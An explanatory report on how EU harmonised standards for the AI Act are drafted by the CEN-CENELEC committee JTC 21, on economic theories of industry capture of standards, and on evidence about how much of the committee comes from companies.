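# Industry's role in writing the technical standards for its own AI products

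## How a technical standard becomes a way to comply with EU law

In the European Union, a company can show that its product meets a safety law by following a technical standard. Private standards bodies write these documents in committees of experts, many of whom work for companies that will later use the standards. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates artificial intelligence according to risk, relies on this arrangement for "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, tools for the police and AI inside medical devices. The Act places broad duties on "providers", the companies that develop these systems. Standards fill in the technical detail, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply.

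The first such standard is EN 18286, on quality management, which covers the procedures, records and responsibilities a provider uses to control its own development work. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, produced it. Their members are the national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the European Commission listed it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Companies could buy and follow the standard before then, but only the listing, known as citation, tied it to the AI Act.

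### Law for the goal, standards for the detail

The split between law and standards is much older than the AI Act. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, a policy called the New Approach has limited EU product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. Before that, legislators tried to write the details for each product into law and could not keep up.

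Essential requirements leave details open, such as how accurate a system must be. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Act does not set an acceptable error rate for a tool that ranks CVs, for example, or specify a test for measuring it. Under the New Approach, a standards committee makes the first attempt to define "appropriate".

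The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets the general rules for that work, and it applies to lifts and pressure equipment as well as to AI. It defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that a recognised body adopts at the Commission's request to help apply EU product law. These standards are voluntary, so a provider may satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act in some other way, but it must then show on its own that it complies. Under the regulation, European standards are also to be "market-driven", to take the public interest and the Commission's policy aims into account, and to rest on consensus. These aims can conflict, and the regulation contains no rule for ranking them.

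Its language on participation is soft. Standards bodies must "encourage and facilitate" the involvement of small firms, consumer organisations and environmental and social groups. Member states are to encourage public authorities to take part "where appropriate". The EU can pay stakeholder organisations for their work on standards. It also makes some of its grants to the standards bodies conditional on these groups having adequate representation, but none of these measures reserves a vote for them.

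### From request to citation

The process begins with a request from the European Commission. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, and replaced it two years later to match the final law. The replacement, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten areas: risk management, datasets, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the law). CEN and CENELEC had a month to accept or refuse it.

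The request also requires each harmonised standard to have an "Annex Z" that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements it doesn't cover. Where applicable, a standard must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". On accuracy, the Commission asked for specifications that ensure an appropriate level and make providers "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels. It asked for metrics with defined levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified". A committee could therefore meet much of the accuracy part of the request with process requirements, which are rules about the steps a firm must take, and write few outcome requirements, which are rules about the result a product must achieve.

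JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, took on the drafting. Experts in its working groups debate the text clause by clause. For quality management, the European Commission wanted a separate European text instead of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that helps organisations manage their AI work. The Commission says in its published answers on AI standards that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and observers. They can point out a mismatch with the law early, but they do not draft the text.

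Once a working group has settled on a draft, CEN and CENELEC open it to public enquiry under the prefix "prEN". The quality management draft was the first AI Act standard to reach this stage, on 30 October 2025 according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Each national body gathers comments in its own country. Slovenia's edition of the draft, for instance, is dated January 2026 in the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The working group then has to deal with the comments and revise the draft.

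Under a 2022 amendment to the European Union's regulation, only representatives of the national bodies can decide whether to accept a request, whether to start new work under it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard. A company therefore has no vote of its own on the final text. It can influence the text earlier, in the working group, and indirectly, through the national committee that decides how the country will vote.

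After a standard is adopted, the Commission compares it with the law. The regulation requires the Commission to assess compliance with the request "together with the European standardisation organisations", so the bodies that produced the draft also help to judge it. The Commission decides whether to cite the standard, but it must publish the reference without delay if the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission may then withhold, restrict or withdraw the citation. Companies, consumer groups and citizens have no right under the regulation to lodge such an objection.

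Citation gives a standard the presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat a system that follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission writes that this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". An inspector who considers a cited standard too lax must still show that the system breaks the law. The presumption does not extend to requirements outside the standard. EN 18286 mainly concerns Article 17, on quality management, so a provider that follows it fully still has to show by other means that its system is accurate and that people can oversee it.

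### How experts and countries take part

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body. Each body runs a "mirror" committee, which discusses the European drafts, settles the country's position and sends a delegation to defend it at JTC 21's plenary meetings. National bodies also nominate the experts in working groups, but those experts contribute in a personal capacity, without a national mandate. This gives influence to people who bring proposed wording and keep attending to defend it.

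An engineer from a large AI company and a lawyer from a university join the committee by the same route. European associations that represent consumers, trade unions and small firms have a separate route, which lets them join the discussions and comment on drafts but not vote. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness, whose job is to publicise the committee's work and bring in new stakeholders, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. Open entry rules do not guarantee a balanced committee, because someone has to pay for an expert's time, and company experts usually have an employer that does.

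### What "certified" means under the AI Act

No outsider examines most high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them (critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes), the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself under Article 43. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The provider may also buy a certificate for EN 18286 from a private auditor, but the Act does not require one, and the certificate would cover the company's management procedures, not how well the product works.

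The eighth area is biometrics, which covers systems that identify people by face, voice or other bodily features, sort them into categories or read their emotions. A provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards may assess its own system. Self-assessment is also open to a provider that has applied common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing or inadequate. A provider that has applied the standards only in part, or that finds none to apply, must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out outside assessments. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law that amended the AI Act, confirms in its recitals that biometric systems are at present the only ones in Annex III for which notified bodies have a role.

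A weak biometric standard would lower the level that counts as compliance and release the provider from the outside examination that might have exposed the weakness. In October 2026, providers could not yet avoid that examination in practice by following a standard, because the necessary standards did not exist.

AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the assessment procedure in those laws. Some of those laws let the manufacturer choose a procedure that relies on harmonised standards. In the EU's amending law, legislators clarified that the manufacturer keeps this choice when the product contains high-risk AI, and that the AI Act does not automatically require a notified body to assess the product. The content of a standard can therefore affect who checks these products too.

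### The timetable and the unfinished drafts

Providers do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. Under the Act, these were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. CEN and CENELEC did not have the standards ready by their first deadline, in April 2025, or their second, in August 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had signed the request setting the second deadline only ten weeks before that deadline.

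Late in 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules only when standards and other support tools were in place, as described in the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so slow drafting of standards can no longer delay the rules by itself. Under the Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the obligations begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the recitals, legislators cited late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Systems already on the market by those dates can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly.

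On 21 October 2026, when European Parliament Research last updated its timeline, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act, and the others were still in development. Two of those had reached the stage at which national bodies circulate a numbered draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) covers cybersecurity, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. The Slovenian editions of both date from July 2026. EN 18286 took a little over six months to go from its Slovenian edition to adoption, and another three to be cited. At that pace, the two drafts would be adopted in January 2027 and cited around April. This forecast is uncertain because it rests on one standard, but it leaves little room for delay. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, and a provider that sees the final text in April would have about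 eight months to adapt before the first obligations begin.

In October 2026 the Commission also proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which would repeal the present one (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The Commission expects the changes to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The proposal includes clearer deadlines and firmer duties to involve small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. Parliament and the member states still have to examine it, so AI standards are still being drafted under the 2012 rules.

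### Current practice, best demonstrated practice and "state of the art"

Providers have to meet the Act's requirements in the light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and the European Commission applies the same measure to the standards in its request. The Commission defined the phrase there as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and "is accepted as good practice in technology". It need not include the latest research if that work is still experimental. This definition is more modest than the everyday sense of the phrase, which suggests the best that anyone can do.

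Suppose that football stadiums use cameras to compare visitors' faces with a list of banned fans. Most vendors' systems wrongly flag one innocent visitor in 1,000. That is current practice, what established firms already do when the committee meets. One vendor has run its system for two seasons, with outside measurement, at one false alarm in 100,000. That is best demonstrated practice, the highest level that any firm or laboratory has shown to be achievable. A few careful firms reach one in 10,000 with methods that the textbooks recommend, and a committee could reasonably call that the state of the art. (The numbers are invented.)

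Most vendors would already meet a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 visitors. A limit of one in 10,000 would force most of them to improve, using known methods. At one in 100,000, only one company might still be able to sell its system, and its record might partly reflect the lighting in the stadiums where the system was used. The committee may thus have honest reasons for setting a standard below the best demonstrated practice. It could also require each vendor to measure and declare its own false alarm rate instead of setting a limit, in which case a system that wrongly flags one visitor in 500 might pass.

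The official definition does not settle which of these texts is right. It depends on what the field accepts as good practice, and the vendors' own engineers are often the people best able to testify to that. They may also be the only ones who have seen the measurements. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell see an important role for technical standards in "encouraging best practices in AI governance" (*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, 2024). For a standard to do that, somebody on the committee has to argue for more than common practice, and the companies with the best evidence that more is possible may also have to pay to meet the higher requirement. Do standards that industry helps to write therefore stay close to current practice, and where they have gone further, why?

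## What economic and political theory predicts when industry writes the standard

For decades, economists and political scientists have studied what happens when an industry writes its own rules, mostly with railways, airlines, doctors and stockbrokers in mind. Some of their theories predict that the rules will be too lax, others that they will be so strict that competitors cannot enter the market.

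### The argument from expertise

The argument for having industry write the standards is that firms know the technology better than anyone else, that outsiders cannot get that knowledge, and that rules written without it fail in practice.

Firms usually know their own technology best, but a standard needs more than technical knowledge. The vendor of a face recognition system for stadiums knows how often the system raised false alarms in tests, which lighting causes errors and what an improvement would cost. But the vendor has no special knowledge of what happens to a fan whom stewards wrongly pull out of the queue. Its engineers also can't settle how many such mistakes are acceptable, because that depends on how much weight to give the fans' interests against the vendor's costs.

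The economic case for self-regulation depends on how badly informed the government is. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, notes that self-regulatory organisations, which industries run to police their own members, can investigate more cheaply than a government because they have more information and interpret it better. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, modelled suppliers of goods whose quality buyers discover only by using them. These suppliers may benefit from setting and enforcing quality standards, especially if they are few and monitoring is cheap. Consumers still do better under government oversight in that model, but Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, object that it assumes government oversight costs nothing.

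Outsiders often lack access, partly because of choices that firms and legislators have made. A law can oblige vendors to hand their test results to an authority, and a university laboratory can buy a product and test it. Where outsiders do lack access, that is also a reason against industry authorship. If only the vendors have seen the measurements, nobody else on the committee can tell whether a vendor is right to call a limit unachievable. The argument for industry authorship also depends on firms sharing what they know even when it leads to a rule that costs them money.

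The claim that rules fail without industry's help is plausible too. A committee with no vendors on it might demand a test that no laboratory can run. Firms can point out such mistakes in a public enquiry, but their comments arrive late, and the drafters may be unable to tell whether an obstacle is real or just a convenient objection. That is a good reason to have company engineers help draft the text, though it doesn't show that they should be in the majority.

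### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can compel people, which no private firm can do, and Stigler listed four things an industry may seek from that power: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing.

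Control over entry is often worth more to an industry than cash, because cash would attract newcomers who would take a share. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if it could have kept new refiners from claiming part of it.

On this account, voters put up with such arrangements because they are badly placed to resist them. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this idea to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Likewise, a company that would have to spend a million euros to comply with a clause in a standard has a reason to send an engineer to every committee meeting, while a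 football fan who might be stopped once in a lifetime does not.

One of Stigler's cases concerns a technical rule, the limit on truck size and weight that every American state had set by the early 1930s. Trucks were then taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. A heavy truck wears out the road however many stations it serves, so concern for the roads cannot explain the difference.

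Stigler then compared the limits across states. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railway journeys were long (trucks competed mainly on short ones), and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks, the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. The comparison suggests that commercial interests and public concern about the roads both shaped the limits, at least for the smaller trucks, but a correlation can't show what the railways did to influence them.

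Stigler did not think industries get everything they want. Official procedures cause costly delays and give outsiders a say. Small firms also have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Even so, a later critique in ProMarket argues that his phrase "as a rule" is an overstatement. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", for which it is remembered.

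### A stricter test for capture

Later writers used that phrase freely, often on thin evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, tried to tighten it. They call regulation captured when it is consistently or repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the interest of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should:

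- say what the public interest required, in a form that others could dispute and refute
- show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Under this test, it is not enough to show that an industry gained from a rule, because almost any rule makes somebody better off. Showing a motive isn't enough either. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney expected the commission to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened.

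Few cases pass Carpenter and Moss's test. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, comes closest. The board admitted no new trunk airlines between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article. But even in this case, they say, nobody has firmly shown how far the airlines' own efforts caused the policy. They acknowledge that their test may miss real cases, since firms rarely leave a record of their intentions, but they think false alarms are currently more common.

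To apply the test, suppose that a draft standard for stadium cameras limits false alarms to one in 10,000 visitors, but the final text only requires each vendor to measure and declare its own rate. The vendors asked for this change, and it saves them money. Their influence is unremarkable by itself, because everyone joins a committee to influence the text. Perhaps the engineers showed that results vary so much with the lighting that a single limit would be meaningless, in which case their expertise improved the standard. Or perhaps everyone in the room had trained on the same textbooks and test photographs, and nobody realized that the system would misidentify some groups of visitors far more often than others. That would be an honest blind spot they shared. If the vendors had data showing that the limit was workable and campaigned against it anyway, that would be evidence of capture.

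The published standard would read the same in all these cases. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need the earlier drafts, the comments on them and preferably the vendors' own test results. Even proof of bad faith over one clause would not meet the definition, which requires a consistent or repeated pattern.

The blind spot is the hardest to separate from capture. Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", in which regulators absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary until they find it hard to think in any other way. They count this as capture only if firms set out to shape prevailing opinion for their own benefit and at the public's expense. A fan whom the camera misidentifies is harmed either way, but the remedy differs. Adding people with different backgrounds to the committee might cure a blind spot, but it would be less effective against vendors who were withholding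 data.

Capture is "weak" if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and "strong" if the public would gain from scrapping or completely replacing it. Scrapping a harmonised standard would remove only the presumption of conformity, because the AI Act's requirements would still apply. A lax standard could therefore leave the public worse off than no standard, even if it contained much sensible advice.

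### When an industry sets the bar too high

Carpenter and Moss distinguish capture that weakens rules, which they call "corrosive", from the older idea of capture that keeps competitors out. In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland published a model of how the older kind can arise. In the model, sellers know how good their work is but buyers don't, as when patients choose a doctor. Every seller therefore gets the same price, which reflects average quality. Better sellers could earn more elsewhere, so some of them leave and average quality falls. A minimum standard keeps out the worst sellers and can make society better off. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, which works through the model, the benefit is greatest where buyers care a lot about quality, demand responds little to price and quality costs little to provide.

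If a profession sets the minimum quality standard to maximise its members' joint profit, it has a reason to push the standard beyond the level that is best for society. A higher minimum raises the price partly because quality improves and partly because fewer sellers remain. Buyers benefit only from the better quality, but the remaining sellers profit from both effects. Leland therefore concluded that a profession's own standard is likely to be too high.

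The same model can also produce a standard that is too low. The price depends on what the most hesitant buyer will pay. If that buyer cares less about quality than the others do, the profession cannot charge for the full value of an improvement and may not make it. Healthcare Economist therefore reports that the profession can set the standard too high or too low. Other results depend on the assumption that better sellers have higher costs. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger reversed that assumption and found that licensing is then no longer always desirable.

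Firms can also use a standard to raise their rivals' costs without shutting them out. Yandle (2008), in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, writes that industries support many regulations for this reason. Even a rule that benefits the public can have this effect. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), accepts that requiring proof of safety for new drugs may benefit the public on balance, but notes that large companies bear the expense far more easily than small innovators.

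Suppose the paperwork for a standard costs €500,000 regardless of a firm's size. That adds €5 per customer for a company with 100,000 customers and €500 per customer for a company with 1,000. Large firms on a committee might therefore accept heavy process requirements, which they can afford and may already meet, but resist outcome requirements that would force them to change the product. The resulting standard would be long and burdensome, and might still do little for safety.

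A pattern like this can have other explanations. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large American firms no longer asked for changes to the limits on cotton dust, and he inferred that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that laws often survive because of inertia, the difficulty of changing them or public support. They also expect firms to unite more easily behind weaker rules, which save all of them money, than behind entry barriers, which help some firms and hurt others. If they are right, a committee that includes both large and small companies and has to reach consensus should be more prone to laxity than to the excessive strictness Leland describes.

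The model in *Test Design* also gives a reason to expect low standards when sellers choose how to prove their quality. Each seller picks a test and can hide a failure by claiming that the test produced no result. Simple pass/fail tests then tend to dominate the market, and a public planner could improve the outcome by raising the pass mark. A standard that lets providers select their own accuracy metrics gives them a similar choice, though a provider that must declare its results would find it harder to hide a bad one.

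### How a threat can make self-regulators stricter

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, studied bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange, which policed its own members for fraud. Van Koten and Ortmann give a numerical example of the model. A client gives a broker money for an investment that will return either 200 or 20. Only the broker sees the result, so if the investment returns 200, a dishonest broker can report 20 and keep the other 180. Fines can keep the broker honest only if somebody investigates. Otherwise the client has to offer a large bonus for reporting the high return. Brokers prefer the bonuses, so a self-regulator that serves brokers will rarely investigate. An earlier version of the work, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), showed that if brokers don't mind risk,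 control over enforcement is as good for them as a monopoly, even though they compete for every client.

Van Koten and Ortmann then add a government to the model. It sees how often the self-regulator investigates and may add its own investigations, which cost more and are ultimately paid for by clients. In their main example, a self-regulator without a government would investigate 32 per cent of the low returns that brokers report, while a government acting alone would investigate 67 per cent. The brokers' side gets a payoff of 10 if the self-regulator stops at 32 per cent and the government steps in, but 11 if the self-regulator investigates 67 per cent and the government stays out. The self-regulator therefore chooses 67 per cent, and the government never has to act.

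The result is fragile because the difference between 10 and 11 is small. When Van Koten and Ortmann made the high return more probable (50 per cent instead of 25), the self-regulator's best choice was to stop at 37 per cent and let the government investigate another 37. This happened partly because each side could choose among only three levels, so the government could not add exactly the missing amount. In their laboratory experiment, people playing the game for money behaved largely as the theory predicts. Because the players could see the payoffs, the experiment shows that people can find the best move in this game, but not that real industries and governments are playing it.

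The threat works only if the government can see what the self-regulator really does. Van Koten changed that assumption, so that the self-regulator could announce strict checks and carry out lax ones. In this version, the self-regulator does no checking and leaves the whole job to the government, at higher cost. In the main laboratory test of this version, 75 to 85 per cent of the paired players had settled on that outcome by the last few rounds. Van Koten's modest remedy is to have someone verify that the self-regulator does what it announced, and penalise it if it does not.

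Self-regulation can also displace other kinds of discipline. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) models a market in which customers can punish a suspect agent by withdrawing their business. In the model, the prospect of official investigations by the industry's own body can weaken that punishment and leave customers worse off.

These models of enforcement apply to JTC 21 only by analogy, because it writes rules and does not inspect anyone. The order of moves is similar, since the Commission sees the committee's full text before deciding whether to cite it. The Commission's record will show whether companies have reason to take the threat of a refusal seriously. But the Commission cannot see in advance how providers will apply the text, and most providers will assess themselves. The more a standard leaves to the provider's judgement, the closer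 the situation is to Van Koten's version.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how a threat affects the content of a standard. Suppose safety is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, current practice is at 50, and each extra point costs the industry €1 million. If the industry offers a standard at 50, the authority may, with probability *p*, reject it and impose level 90. The industry would then pay €40 million for the 40 extra points and another €10 million for disruption, because firms would have to redesign their products in a hurry.

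Offering only 50 therefore has an expected cost of 50*p* million euros. An offer at a higher level *x* costs *x* − 50 million. If the authority is sure to accept it, the industry will go no higher than the point where the two costs are equal:

*x* = 50 + 50*p*

With no threat, the standard stays at 50. The industry would accept 60 if the chance of intervention were 20 per cent, and 80 if it were 60 per cent. At an 80 per cent chance it would accept 90, even though the authority might still not act, because it wants to avoid the disruption. If the disruption did no harm, the industry would offer 90 only if intervention were certain.

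The formula gives the most that the industry would offer, but it may be able to offer less. Suppose that *p* is 0.6, but that an offer of 60 would cut the chance of intervention to 0.2. The industry would pay €10 million for the first ten points and face a one-in-five risk of paying €40 million more (€30 million for the remaining points and €10 million for disruption). Its expected cost would be €18 million, compared with €30 million for a safe offer of 80, so it would do better to offer 60. A vague threat of intervention therefore achieves less than a commitment to reject any offer below a stated level, because a token improvement can make intervention unlikely.

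The example also assumes that the authority knows what level 90 is and that firms can reach it. The authority may have to learn this from the same engineers who are negotiating the standard. If they persuade it that 70 is the highest achievable level, the threat weakens, because the strictest standard the industry could then face is 70. Safety also rarely fits on one scale, and a committee could strengthen the documentation requirements while weakening those on accuracy. The example leaves out court claims, bad publicity and the engineers' professional pride, all of which might push a standard upwards.

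Companies in the same industry may also want different standards. Suppose one company already works at level 80 and the others at 50. A standard at 80 would cost that company nothing and its rivals a lot, so it might argue for 80 even without a threat from the authority. The others would resist, and in a committee that works by consensus they could probably keep the standard well below 80.

Theory cannot predict which of these forces will prevail in a particular committee. If a standard was set at 60, the companies might have feared intervention, or a firm already at 60 might have wanted to burden its competitors. The engineers might also have believed that 60 was the right level. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing who sat on the committee, who paid them and what they argued for.

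## Who sits on the EU's AI standards committee, and what members report

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of the people who work in JTC 21. Members can look each other up on an internal platform, but a code of conduct restricts what they may tell outsiders about one another. Outsiders therefore have to estimate how many members work for companies, and two published estimates differ on whether most do.

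### A count from LinkedIn

The estimate that puts business in the majority comes from *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels. Its researchers identified 143 people. They searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others had described as taking part, and found a few more through conference pages and similar sources.

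| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else (the remainder) | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55 per cent adds corporations and consultancies together.

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two and Google at least one. The list also included six former employees of IBM, two each of Google and Huawei, and one of Microsoft. Philips and DEKRA, a German testing company, had two representatives each, but most European companies had only one. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones.

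Current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Amazon and Google make up about a tenth of the 143 members. If large technology companies dominate the committee, as Corporate Europe Observatory argues, it must be through something other than the number of their employees on it.

The list depends on what people say about themselves online. Several insiders told the researchers that it looked accurate, but the researchers could not confirm every name. They saw no reason to expect one group to be more open than another. That is debatable, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee and a civil servant does not. Some companies may also prefer their engineers to keep quiet about being members.

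It is also unclear how much of the committee the list covers. In January 2025 the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts. That July, JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke of over 1,000 experts from more than 25 countries (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). The larger number may include people who sit only on national mirror committees. The list covers up to 70 per cent of the experts or as little as 14 per cent, depending on which total is right.

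### The committee's own questionnaire

The European Commission had no official figures of its own, but it did not dispute those that Corporate Europe Observatory sent. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness surveyed members from 14 to 31 March 2025 about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented, according to ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2025). The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that, according to the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give the number of replies or the share of each group.

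The results went onto the internal platform in August. In the September issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the task group promised a synthesis. In the December issue, ETUC listed the survey's topics, including members' experience and their familiarity with fundamental rights, but gave no figures.

Both estimates could have been made in good faith, because much depends on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with business because they do not have to declare publicly who pays them, but a consultant answering a questionnaire might well tick "independent". If all 29 people in the last row of the table are officials or independents, they and the academics, think tanks and civil society make up 65 of the 143 people, or 45 per cent. If just seven of the 24 consultants also call themselves independent, the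 total rises to 72, and business is in the minority.

Members from outside industry may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire, because it was about inclusiveness and came from a task group that a trade union confederation leads. For example, suppose 120 of a committee's 200 members work for companies. If a quarter of them reply, and 60 per cent of the other members, the task group receives 30 answers from companies and 48 from everyone else. People from outside industry would then be 62 per cent of respondents but only 40 per cent of the committee. ETUC planned to compare the answers with attendance records from plenary meetings, which might reveal such a gap.

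The Commission could not check the answers itself, because the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. An engineer from an American company who joined through Ireland, for example, appears as an expert from Ireland.

### Who votes, who leads and who writes

Firmer numbers exist for some of the national committees, which matter because the national bodies hold the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three that publish their membership, a small sample, and found that industry held a majority on each. Civil society made up 4 per cent of the French AI committee. It had two of the 89 members on the committee in the United Kingdom, whose standards body still takes part in European work. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and Philips had more branches on the committee than there were civil society organisations.

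Leadership is more mixed. A working group's leader, the convenor, judges when the group has reached consensus. Corporate Europe Observatory calls this a significant power in the international AI committee, where company employees often hold it. In JTC 21, Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation for small firms, leads Working Group 2, where experts draft some of the most important standards, including those on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Small firms are still part of industry, though, and may want cheap standards as much as large firms do. When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, the editor of the quality management draft worked for Microsoft.

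Microsoft employees also regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed, not their employer's. One JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that heads can still exert influence through tone and timing, for example by asking for clarification at the right moment or supporting a position without enthusiasm.

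Most members write very little. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people really follow the work and that at most five write the standards. If that is typical, a count of members is a poor guide to who writes the standards, because a few company engineers could write them for a committee made up mostly of professors, or the reverse.

In October 2025, deadline pressure threatened to shrink the group writing the standards even further. The Technical Board, which oversees all of CEN and CENELEC's work, asked JTC 21 to give six of its most delayed drafts to small groups of "already active experts". The working groups would then see the finished texts for information and final comments, according to the November issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven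 process* (2025) reports that the leaders of several of the AI standards asked the board to restore the consensus process. The committee's chair responded with a plan meant to take the objections into account. Choosing people who are already active is a sensible way to finish quickly, but it favours those whose employers have been paying for their time.

### How influence works in the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed "over ten" people for its account of what happens inside JTC 21, and several asked to remain anonymous. The interviewees it names include Hallensleben, his vice-chair and people from trade union, consumer and civil liberties organisations, but nobody from a large technology company. Corporate Europe Observatory has campaigned for changes to the process, so it has taken a side in the debate.

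*Inclusive AI governance* (2023), by the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on an even smaller but better-mixed sample. The institute interviewed seven people in spring 2022, including employees of Huawei and the consultancy Ernst & Young, and held a workshop with 25 participants, fewer than half of whom took an active part. Most of the JTC 21 experts whose names were public declined to be interviewed, and the committee had barely started work. A research laboratory that IBM helps to run funded the project.

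A company with offices in several EU countries can join the standards body in each of them. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such a company pays the membership fee and then asks for a place in the delegation. An anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands at once and expressing very similar opinions. The expert first took this for consensus, then realised that they "all have the same line manager". Dornier described a milder case, in which an expert defended a comment by a colleague from the same company who was representing another country.

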